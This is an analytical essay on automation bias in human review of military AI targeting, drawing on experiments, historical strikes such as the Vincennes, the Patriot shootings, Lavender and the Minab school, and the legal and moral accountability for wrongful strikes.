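Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a lorry that the software has labelled a missile launcher, or to overlook something the software does not mention, such as an ambulance parked beside a real launcher. Highly reliable machines make the problem worse, because someone who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully. *What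 is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

Time pressure makes it harder for an officer to reject a label than to accept it. Rejecting it means examining the image, forming an opinion and perhaps consulting another source, while accepting it takes one keystroke.

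Workload has a similar effect even when no single decision is urgent. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a US Army team of 20 that used Maven to do targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Suppose a proper review takes an hour, and three officers each work ten hours a day. They can review 30 targets properly, so to review 50 they must cut each review to 36 minutes. At 1,000 strikes a day, a pace that Responsible Statecraft says people cannot keep up with, they would have less than two minutes per target.

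Loss of skill takes longer to appear. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automating part of a task can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills. An officer who has not searched raw images for a year may struggle to recognise a launcher without a box drawn around it. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a related risk of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave hard choices to software gradually lose the ability to make them. The argument is plausible, but the paper has no data on how quickly this happens. The Pentagon may not have any either, because Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the department was monitoring how AI tools affect their users.

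Software can also narrow the choice before any review begins. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a screen on which an AI highlights one building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The officer can refuse to attack that building but may never learn which alternatives the AI left out.

### Experiments on checking a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer, which they did 23 per cent of the time.

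With AI advice, the estimated rate of switching was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But the differences are fairly small, and some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake.

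In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong but the picture was clear enough for participants to check, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing.

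Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates how much people distrust AI. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, the expected total is about 524 trials, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to count as rejections cases in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it, even though the cadet agreed with the advice.

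People did much worse in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

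When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 participants). In those cases, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second, which is worse than chance. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes. Making it look less human hardly helped, as participants still changed their answer about 65 per cent of the time when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

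The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. But the contrast with the West Point experiment is informative, because the cadets had learned which features to look for and could check them in the picture, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's answer. Participants who had been less confident at the start were also more likely to defer to the robot.

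Dobos and colleagues found the same reliance on direct evidence among 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who approached friendly soldiers. Some clips had labels imitating an AI's output, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. The researchers had told participants that the labels could be inaccurate, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

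The largest study of military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky says they were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. This difference disappeared when they received more detailed information.

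This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to AI. However, comparing approval rates for AI and human advice does not show how often participants would catch a mistake, because they might trust both too much. Accepting AI advice more readily is an improvement only if the advice is good. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study, and an experiment cannot reproduce months of war in which commanders keep asking for more targets.

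Advice can also change how people weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months, then gave them a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. After advice to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed it again. The robot and the human had almost the same influence. The study had no group that received no advice, so it is hard to know how many cadets would have changed their answers anyway. The result is still a reason for concern about proportionality decisions, where there is no correct answer that an officer can check against the picture.

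Evidence on language models comes mainly from outside the military. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Using a second language model as the reviewer is not an easy solution, because models that the same paper tested on clinical notes were poor at noticing missing information, and five attempted remedies did not fix this.

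### Oversight rules and the evidence that review can work

Many governments have relied on human review without checking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents on algorithms in areas such as policing, courts and child welfare. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that most of these policies assume abilities people lack. People struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, so they often accept its bad advice and overrule its good advice.

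London police officers thought that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overruled risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. None of the seven policies that demanded meaningful input defined the term.

Green also warns that rules against "solely" automated decisions reward organisations for adding a person who rubber-stamps the result. Weapons makers may have the same incentive, because hardware that requires approval of each target could mean that a weapon no longer meets the Geneva definition.

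The best evidence that people do not simply defer to a computer comes from a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a fault had produced some wrong scores, and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They overrode many of the errors even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had information besides the score, including what the caller had said.

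*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives further reason for optimism. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did tasks close to their real work found much weaker bias or none.

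These findings do not support a single error rate for human reviewers, because reviewers do better when they know the task, care about the result and can see evidence that does not come from the machine. An officer approving strikes may know the task and care about the result but lack independent evidence or enough time.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar and computers to track aircraft. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers ordered them to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

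The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* describes 3 minutes and 45 seconds of frantic work in the command centre, where one team was still trying to sink the gunboats. During that time, crew members reported that the aircraft was transmitting an identification code associated with Iranian F-14s. But the ship's data tapes contain only a civilian code and show the aircraft climbing steadily, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

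The American military first said that the aircraft was diving and outside the normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found it was climbing and had stayed inside the corridor.

Kahn and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The other accounts support a narrower conclusion, that Aegis recorded the right altitude and code but the crew had to interpret them and, under stress, misread them or saw what they expected to see. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, citing leaked findings, that sailors then passed faulty information to the captain.

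The captain of the Vincennes could have learned that the aircraft was climbing if someone had read out its altitude twice, a few seconds apart. He could also have asked the frigate Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile shortly before the Vincennes fired. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed". The captain approved the attack anyway because he believed he might lose his ship if he waited.

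A veto that checked the captain's authorisation, the area and the time would have allowed the missile launch. A veto with its own receiver might have stopped it if its rules prohibited firing at a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code. But an enemy pilot could also climb and transmit a civilian code, so a navy might not accept such a rule.

### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

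According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), human operators had the final decision in both cases but trusted the system's output. Army investigators found that automation bias was common among Patriot crews, who had a culture of "trusting the system without question". Horowitz and Kahn describe a wider failure, in which the equipment failed to recognise friendly aircraft and established practice favoured the automated settings.

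The Tornado was flying home towards friendly territory, and other military units knew that allied aircraft were using the area. The Patriot crew had poor access to that information because its unit was missing some of its communications equipment. The crew could still have waited, and a British inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, a crew that believes an anti-radiation missile is heading for its radar has a strong reason not to wait.

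The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data, while the Patriot crews believed an incorrect classification. Telling officers to trust their machines less might have saved the Tornado, but not the airliner. In both cases, the crews needed a quick way to check what they believed against a separate source, such as another ship or a list of friendly flights.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is a decision-support system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an account of it by unnamed intelligence officers. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, gives a total of more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war and mentions reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. According to +972's sources, reviewers used that time mainly to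 check that the target was a man. Responsible Statecraft, which is strongly critical of military AI, repeats the magazine's claim that officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE states the army's principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. A 20-second approval by a commander would satisfy that principle, which doesn't specify how carefully the commander must decide.

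Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the main human decision was where to set the threshold for treating someone as a target, and commanders made it before any individual review.

The number of targets alone cannot settle the dispute. One person spending 20 seconds on each target could review 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, which a team of 40 could finish in four working weeks. Records of how long each review lasted and how often reviewers refused approval would be much better evidence, but none are public.

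In 20 seconds, a reviewer could read a name and a score and listen to part of a recording. With more time, the reviewer could check whether a phone had changed hands, whether the evidence came from more than one source, and who else was at the address. The reviewer could then ask for more information or refuse to approve the target. Analysts did much of this work if the army's account is correct, but if +972's is correct, they formally approved each target without time to discover most kinds of mistake.

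### Adding a reviewer to the example of 500 vehicles

The drone searching for missile launchers among 500 vehicles flagged 9.5 launchers and 9.8 other vehicles on average. Suppose an officer now reviews every flag and never wrongly rejects a launcher. If *c* is the share of false flags that the officer catches, the share of approved strikes that are wrong is:

wrong share = 9.8(1 − *c*) / [9.5 + 9.8(1 − *c*)]

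| Share of false flags caught | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 9.8 | 51% |
| 20% | 9.5 | 7.8 | 45% |
| 50% | 9.5 | 4.9 | 34% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 9% |

The same circuit passes every approved strike in the table, because in each row an identified officer has entered a valid code for a vehicle inside the permitted area. Its log would therefore look equally good for an officer who catches 90 per cent of false flags and one who catches 20 per cent. If the officer caught only about 30 per cent, the rate at which physicians caught errors in AI-drafted messages, 42 per cent of approved strikes would be wrong. Checking vehicles is a different task from checking medical messages, so this figure only illustrates how many wrong strikes a mediocre reviewer could approve.

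A limit of four engagements works much better with a good reviewer, because refusals do not count towards it. With the officer who catches 90 per cent, the four attacks hit about 3.6 launchers and 0.4 other vehicles on average. With the officer who catches 20 per cent, they hit about 2.2 launchers and 1.8 other vehicles.

Improving the AI can matter more than improving the reviewer. With the better AI, which flags only one in 1,000 of the other vehicles, an officer who catches just 20 per cent of false flags would approve wrong strikes about 4 per cent of the time. The careful officer would approve them more often with the original AI.

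But if the AI's error rate returned to one in 50 in unfamiliar terrain, the same officer would again approve wrong strikes 45 per cent of the time. The officer's checks matter most in these conditions, and months of accurate suggestions may have made those checks worse.

### What an assessor can measure

Review time is the easiest thing to record, and an assessor should compare it with the time the necessary checks take. If loading recent video and checking a map of nearby buildings takes 90 seconds, an officer who approves in 20 seconds has not done both. A long review is weaker evidence that the officer did the checks, since the officer may have been waiting for a radio call. Averages can also mislead, because a unit that spends an hour on one target and ten seconds on each of the next 20 averages about three minutes per target.

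The rejection rate means little unless the assessor knows how many flags are false. In the original example, a perfect reviewer would reject 51 per cent of flags, the officer who catches 90 per cent of false flags would reject 46 per cent, and the one who catches 20 per cent would reject 10 per cent. With the better AI, a perfect reviewer would reject about 5 per cent. A high rejection rate also does not prove that the officer is exercising judgement. An officer who rejected half of all flags at random would spare many civilian vehicles but also many launchers, and 51 per cent of the approved strikes would still be wrong.

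Planted errors measure *c* more directly. In an exercise with no live weapon, the assessor can mix false flags with genuine ones without telling the officer which are which. The errors should be of different kinds, such as a lorry labelled as a launcher, a correct label on an image that is several hours old, and a real launcher with an ambulance beside it. Twenty planted errors would usually be enough to distinguish an officer who catches 90 per cent from one who catches 20 per cent, but not to give a precise figure. If an officer catches 18 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 68 and 99 per cent. The assessor should repeat the test late in a long shift and with a realistic queue of targets, because an officer will probably do better when rested and studying one image than in a war.

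The test can also distinguish poor eyesight from automation bias. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies people who look for cyber attacks on drones, records each person's judgement before and after they see the AI's advice. One of its measures is how well people keep a correct first judgement when the advice is wrong. A targeting console could similarly have the officer classify a vehicle before it displays the AI's label. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before people see AI advice, so the procedure might improve decisions as well as measure them. But if the console shows only vehicles the AI has flagged, the officer already knows how the AI classified them, so the designer would have to include some that the AI did not flag.

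Independent information is harder to quantify, but the assessor can list everything on the officer's screen and trace where it came from. If the image, the label and the estimate of nearby civilians all come from the same software, the officer has nothing to check them against. A live report from an observer, or video that the officer can move and enlarge, provides a real check. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* warns that interfaces which hide uncertainty or limit overrides make an operator's intervention largely symbolic. It also argues that designers and commanders often have more influence than the operator. That is a good reason to examine their decisions too, but only someone with current information can notice an ambulance that arrived a minute ago.

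Finally, the assessor should find out whether refusing carries a penalty. Some penalties are built into the console, such as when approval takes one click but refusal requires a written explanation. Others come from the unit. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks of any conflict, commanders start demanding new targets. An officer who refuses many of them may worry about looking slow or timid. The assessor can ask for the records of recent refusals, check whether a superior reversed them, and interview the officers privately about what happened next. If a unit has no refusals even though many of its flags were false, its officers either did not notice the errors or did not feel free to refuse.

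## Tracing who is responsible after an unlawful or mistaken strike

When an officer fails to notice that a target was wrongly flagged and the weapon kills the wrong people, someone has to work out who should answer for the deaths. An accountability gap exists if the strike was wrongful but no one can fairly or legally be held responsible for it.

An officer has authorised the drone from the earlier example, which searches for missile launchers among 500 vehicles, to make up to four attacks before noon. On the third, the drone mistakes a farmer's lorry for a launcher and kills the farmer and his two sons. The veto works correctly throughout. A draft of the Geneva text from early 2026 stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines, a provision that Stop Killer Robots welcomed in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). That rules out blaming the drone and leaves the officer who authorised the attacks,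 the commander who ordered the mission, the company that built the drone, and the state that used it.

### The operator

To convict the operator of attacking civilians, a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court must prove intent and knowledge. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, people intend a death if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The first Additional Protocol uses the word "wilfully", which judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted as including recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious risk. Carelessness is not enough under either text.

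The officer wanted to destroy launchers and never saw the lorry, so the prosecutor cannot prove that the officer intended to attack civilians. Recklessness depends on what the officer knew about the software. About half of the vehicles flagged by the original AI are not launchers, and an officer who knew this and signed anyway would have little defence.

With the better AI, only about 5 per cent of flags are false. The chance that a mission of four attacks hits at least one wrong vehicle is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. An officer might honestly consider that risk acceptable. But over 100 such missions, the drones would hit about 20 wrong vehicles. A criminal court judges what one person knew about one attack, and deaths can be unlikely in each mission an operator approves even when they are practically certain over the whole campaign.

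Under the American Uniform Code of Military Justice, dereliction of duty is an offence even if it is only negligent. The prosecutor would still have to identify a duty the officer neglected, and nobody had told this officer to look at each vehicle before the drone attacked it.

### The commander

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible for it if the prosecutor can prove the necessary state of mind. This is easier to prove against a commander who has ordered 100 missions than against the operator of one, because the commander will have received reports of earlier wrong strikes. If ten lorries have already been destroyed by mistake, the commander will find it hard to claim that the eleventh was unforeseen.

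Commanders can also be liable for crimes they did not order. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers a military commander who had effective control over the forces involved, knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in response. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent.

However, this kind of liability depends on a crime by a subordinate. The drone is equipment and cannot commit a crime, and an operator who had no criminal intent did not commit one either. A commander who should have known that the AI was unreliable may therefore avoid conviction. The prosecutor would instead have to prove that the commander's own decision to use the drone was at least reckless.

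### The developer and manufacturer

The farmer's widow might sue the manufacturer. She would normally have to prove that the drone was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. If the company said its software would wrongly flag 2 per cent of ordinary vehicles, and it does, the software performs as promised. She could argue that a safer design was available, or that the company failed to warn the military that the software would do worse on muddy roads. But her experts may be unable to explain why the model mistook this lorry for a launcher, whereas they could often trace an error in conventional code to a specific instruction.

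In the United States, she would probably lose before a court reached these questions. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors whose equipment met reasonably precise government specifications, if they had warned the government of dangers it did not know about. In Koohi v. United States (1992), relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the American government and companies involved in building Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case under an exception for combat activities, which it also applied to the companies. Legislators and judges created this part of the accountability gap before modern AI existed.

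A developer could in principle face criminal charges. Yasmin Afina told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that companies have an interest in avoiding criminal liability for neglecting due diligence, even if developing AI more slowly is commercially unattractive. The chair doubted that the legal risk would influence them enough. A prosecutor would have to connect an engineer's choices with a death that might occur years later, after a government had tested, bought and deployed the drone.

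### The state

A state can be responsible without any individual being guilty. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations. Soldiers are part of the state, so it is responsible for what they do whether they use a drone or a rifle, even if they exceed their orders.

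Proving a breach is harder. Under the rule on precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An honest mistake after proper checks may not break the rule. To show that the checks were inadequate, the claimant needs to know how the military tested the AI, what error rate it found and what it told the officer. The military holds those records.

Sometimes nobody can establish who launched the weapon. Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office warned the Lords committee that military AI can lead to actions that are hard to attribute. Vincent Boulanin pointed out that this problem arises with robots in general.

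A claimant with good evidence also needs a court with jurisdiction, or a government willing to settle. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, and no court decided whether the attack was unlawful. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

### Whether anyone deserves the blame

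Legislators could make convictions and lawsuits easier, but two philosophers have argued that blaming anyone for certain machine actions would be unfair even if the law allowed it.

Andreas Matthias introduced the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine can do this and can pass responsibility to a user by explaining how the machine works. But a machine that keeps learning may come to follow rules that neither its maker nor its user has seen. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

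Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they determine its choices. The commander did not choose the target and could not have controlled the choice. Nobody can meaningfully punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

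Both arguments fit a more independent machine than the drone in the example. If the designer has locked the drone's model, it does not learn during the mission, and its error is more like an instrument malfunction than a decision to kill a farmer. Its makers still cannot predict every mistake, but they can measure how often it makes them.

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), by contrast, argues that if politicians and commanders deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, might cause unpredictable deaths, they are morally responsible for any that occur. Designers, manufacturers and operators who have the same information share the responsibility. Miller appeals to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when people do not understand how a technology may cause harm.

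This is a good reply to Sparrow on behalf of the dead soldiers. Someone who fires a rifle into a wood cannot predict who will be hit, and nobody would accept that as an excuse. The reply is less satisfying when the known risk was small and the commander took proper care. The commander is then responsible for a reasonable decision that had a terrible result. Miller can accept this, because he distinguishes being responsible from deserving blame, but the farmer's widow may still feel that nobody has answered for the deaths.

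Miller also argues that responsibility can be collective. In his example, a soldier reports that a man seems to be planting a bomb, a drone crew studies close-up video, a commander gives an order and an operator fires. Each acts intentionally towards a shared end, so each is individually responsible for the killing, jointly with the others. The analysts who identify the man are as much a part of this joint action as the operator who fires.

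In the case of the lorry, this account more easily covers the people who tested the AI for this mission and those who planned the attack. It is harder to apply to an engineer who worked on vehicle recognition five years earlier and knew nothing of the mission, because Miller's definition of a joint action requires a shared end. In practice, an inquiry might also find some fault at every level and punish nobody.

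His more practical suggestion is to redesign people's jobs so that their duties are clear before anything goes wrong. For example, a military could make one named officer responsible for checking the AI's error rate in each new area and give that officer the power to cancel the mission. A prosecutor could then charge an officer who skipped the check with dereliction of duty, without proving intent to kill civilians. If everyone did their job properly and the drone still hit the lorry, there would be nobody to punish, but that is also true of some accidents with ordinary weapons.

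A government can owe compensation even if no individual deserves punishment, so state responsibility weakens the claim that autonomous weapons create a legal vacuum. It does not fully meet Sparrow's objection, because he wants a person to answer for the killing, and a government department can pay and change its procedures but cannot feel guilt or serve a prison sentence.

### The moral crumple zone

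Someone may also receive blame that belongs largely to others. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protect the technology's reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

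One example from the courts is a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software had failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who according to investigators had been looking at a phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

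Vasquez was to blame for her carelessness, but it was only one of the causes. An officer who approves an AI's targets could end up in the same position. The veto records that officer's authorisation for every attack, but it may not record who bought the AI, who demanded 50 targets a day or who decided that each review should take 20 seconds.

An assessor can check for misplaced blame by asking what each person could have changed. If the officer who approved the attack on the lorry had the time, information and authority to reject it, that officer may deserve much of the blame. But if the officer saw only a label and a button, and refusing would have meant trouble with a superior, the people who arranged the work that way deserve more of it.

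### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes help separate the effects of autonomy from older problems, because people selected both targets.

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building, which it believed the Taliban were using. When the coordinates it had been given led to an open field, the crew picked a large building nearby that resembled the description. According to General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters about a minute before firing. Headquarters had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody there noticed the match.

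Military investigators found that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict. General Joseph Votel, who presented the findings in April 2016, said this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary measures such as reprimands, counselling and removal from command, but none faced criminal charges.

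An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and wrongly concluded that he was preparing a bombing. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found errors, confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved his commanders' recommendations, which did not include disciplining anyone.

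Neither strike led to a criminal trial, probably because war crimes law usually requires proof of more than carelessness and because the military was investigating its own people in each case. Autonomous weapons cannot be the reason. Two famous cases do not show how often such strikes go unprosecuted, but they make it doubtful that keeping a human in the loop would by itself ensure accountability.

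Autonomy would still have made the investigations harder. Said could ask the analysts why they thought the car was carrying explosives. In the example of the lorry, nobody formed a belief about the vehicle, so investigators would have to infer from test data why the model mislabelled it. Investigators could also judge the Kunduz crew's choice of building, whereas the officer who authorised four attacks did not choose the lorry.

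### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes children waiting in the school for their parents, whom staff had called after bombs began falling on Tehran. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children.

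The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's sources said the military's own damage assessments pointed to American responsibility within a week. A UN fact-finding mission interviewed 73 people for its report on Iran and studied satellite images, videos and munitions. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission identified an American Tomahawk cruise missile and concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact". This is consistent with an accurate strike on a building the Americans wrongly thought was military. People choose a Tomahawk's target before launch, so the questions about AI concern how the school became a target.

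Several news reports agree that the targeting information was years out of date. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a software tool that was not connected to the official target database. An optional procedure called target vetting might have caught the mistake, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

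Cohen reports a more serious allegation from unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. They said senior commanders bypassed database warnings about old intelligence, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. If the allegation is true, the commanders had a reason to check the intelligence, which would be important evidence of recklessness, depending on how specific the warnings were.

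The part AI played is still in dispute. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials acknowledged using Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign. This does not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target. In March, former military officials and others told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human analysts had missed the changes at the site and that the base had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades.

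Seven months later, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, old images and overreliance on AI. Both accounts may be right. People could have put the base on the list years ago, and officers could then have relied too much on software that let them plan attacks quickly. But Albergotti's sources spoke before the investigation was complete, and Bloomberg's summary does not describe the overreliance. For now, it is reasonable to treat AI's use in the campaign as established and its contribution to this strike as an allegation.

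Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) described the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Such a failure would be a breach by the state even if nobody intended to kill children. The UN mission went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Crust News quoted the mission as saying that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence".

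"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need. The UN mission's findings are not legally binding, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and the American government rejects them. The mission also cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, so the court's prosecutors could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States can veto a referral.

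In its second case, from the same day, the mission blamed American missiles for killing 22 people in a sports complex and homes in the city of Lamerd. US Central Command, which runs the campaign, denies responsibility. Both strikes led to disputes over who should answer for them, even without autonomous weapons.

Within the United States, progress depends largely on the Pentagon. An officer from outside Central Command led its investigation and reportedly submitted a first version in April. Central Command then held the report. An official told Cohen the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Other sources said Central Command had restricted access to the interviews and leaders had not ordered a standard intelligence review. By contrast, the Pentagon admitted responsibility for the Kabul strike in less than a month.

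In June, Amnesty International USA asked that the investigation cover the use of AI and that the authorities prosecute anyone against whom there is sufficient evidence. In mid-October the report was still unpublished, and Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections. By then, news reports had not identified anyone criminally charged or disciplined over the strike.

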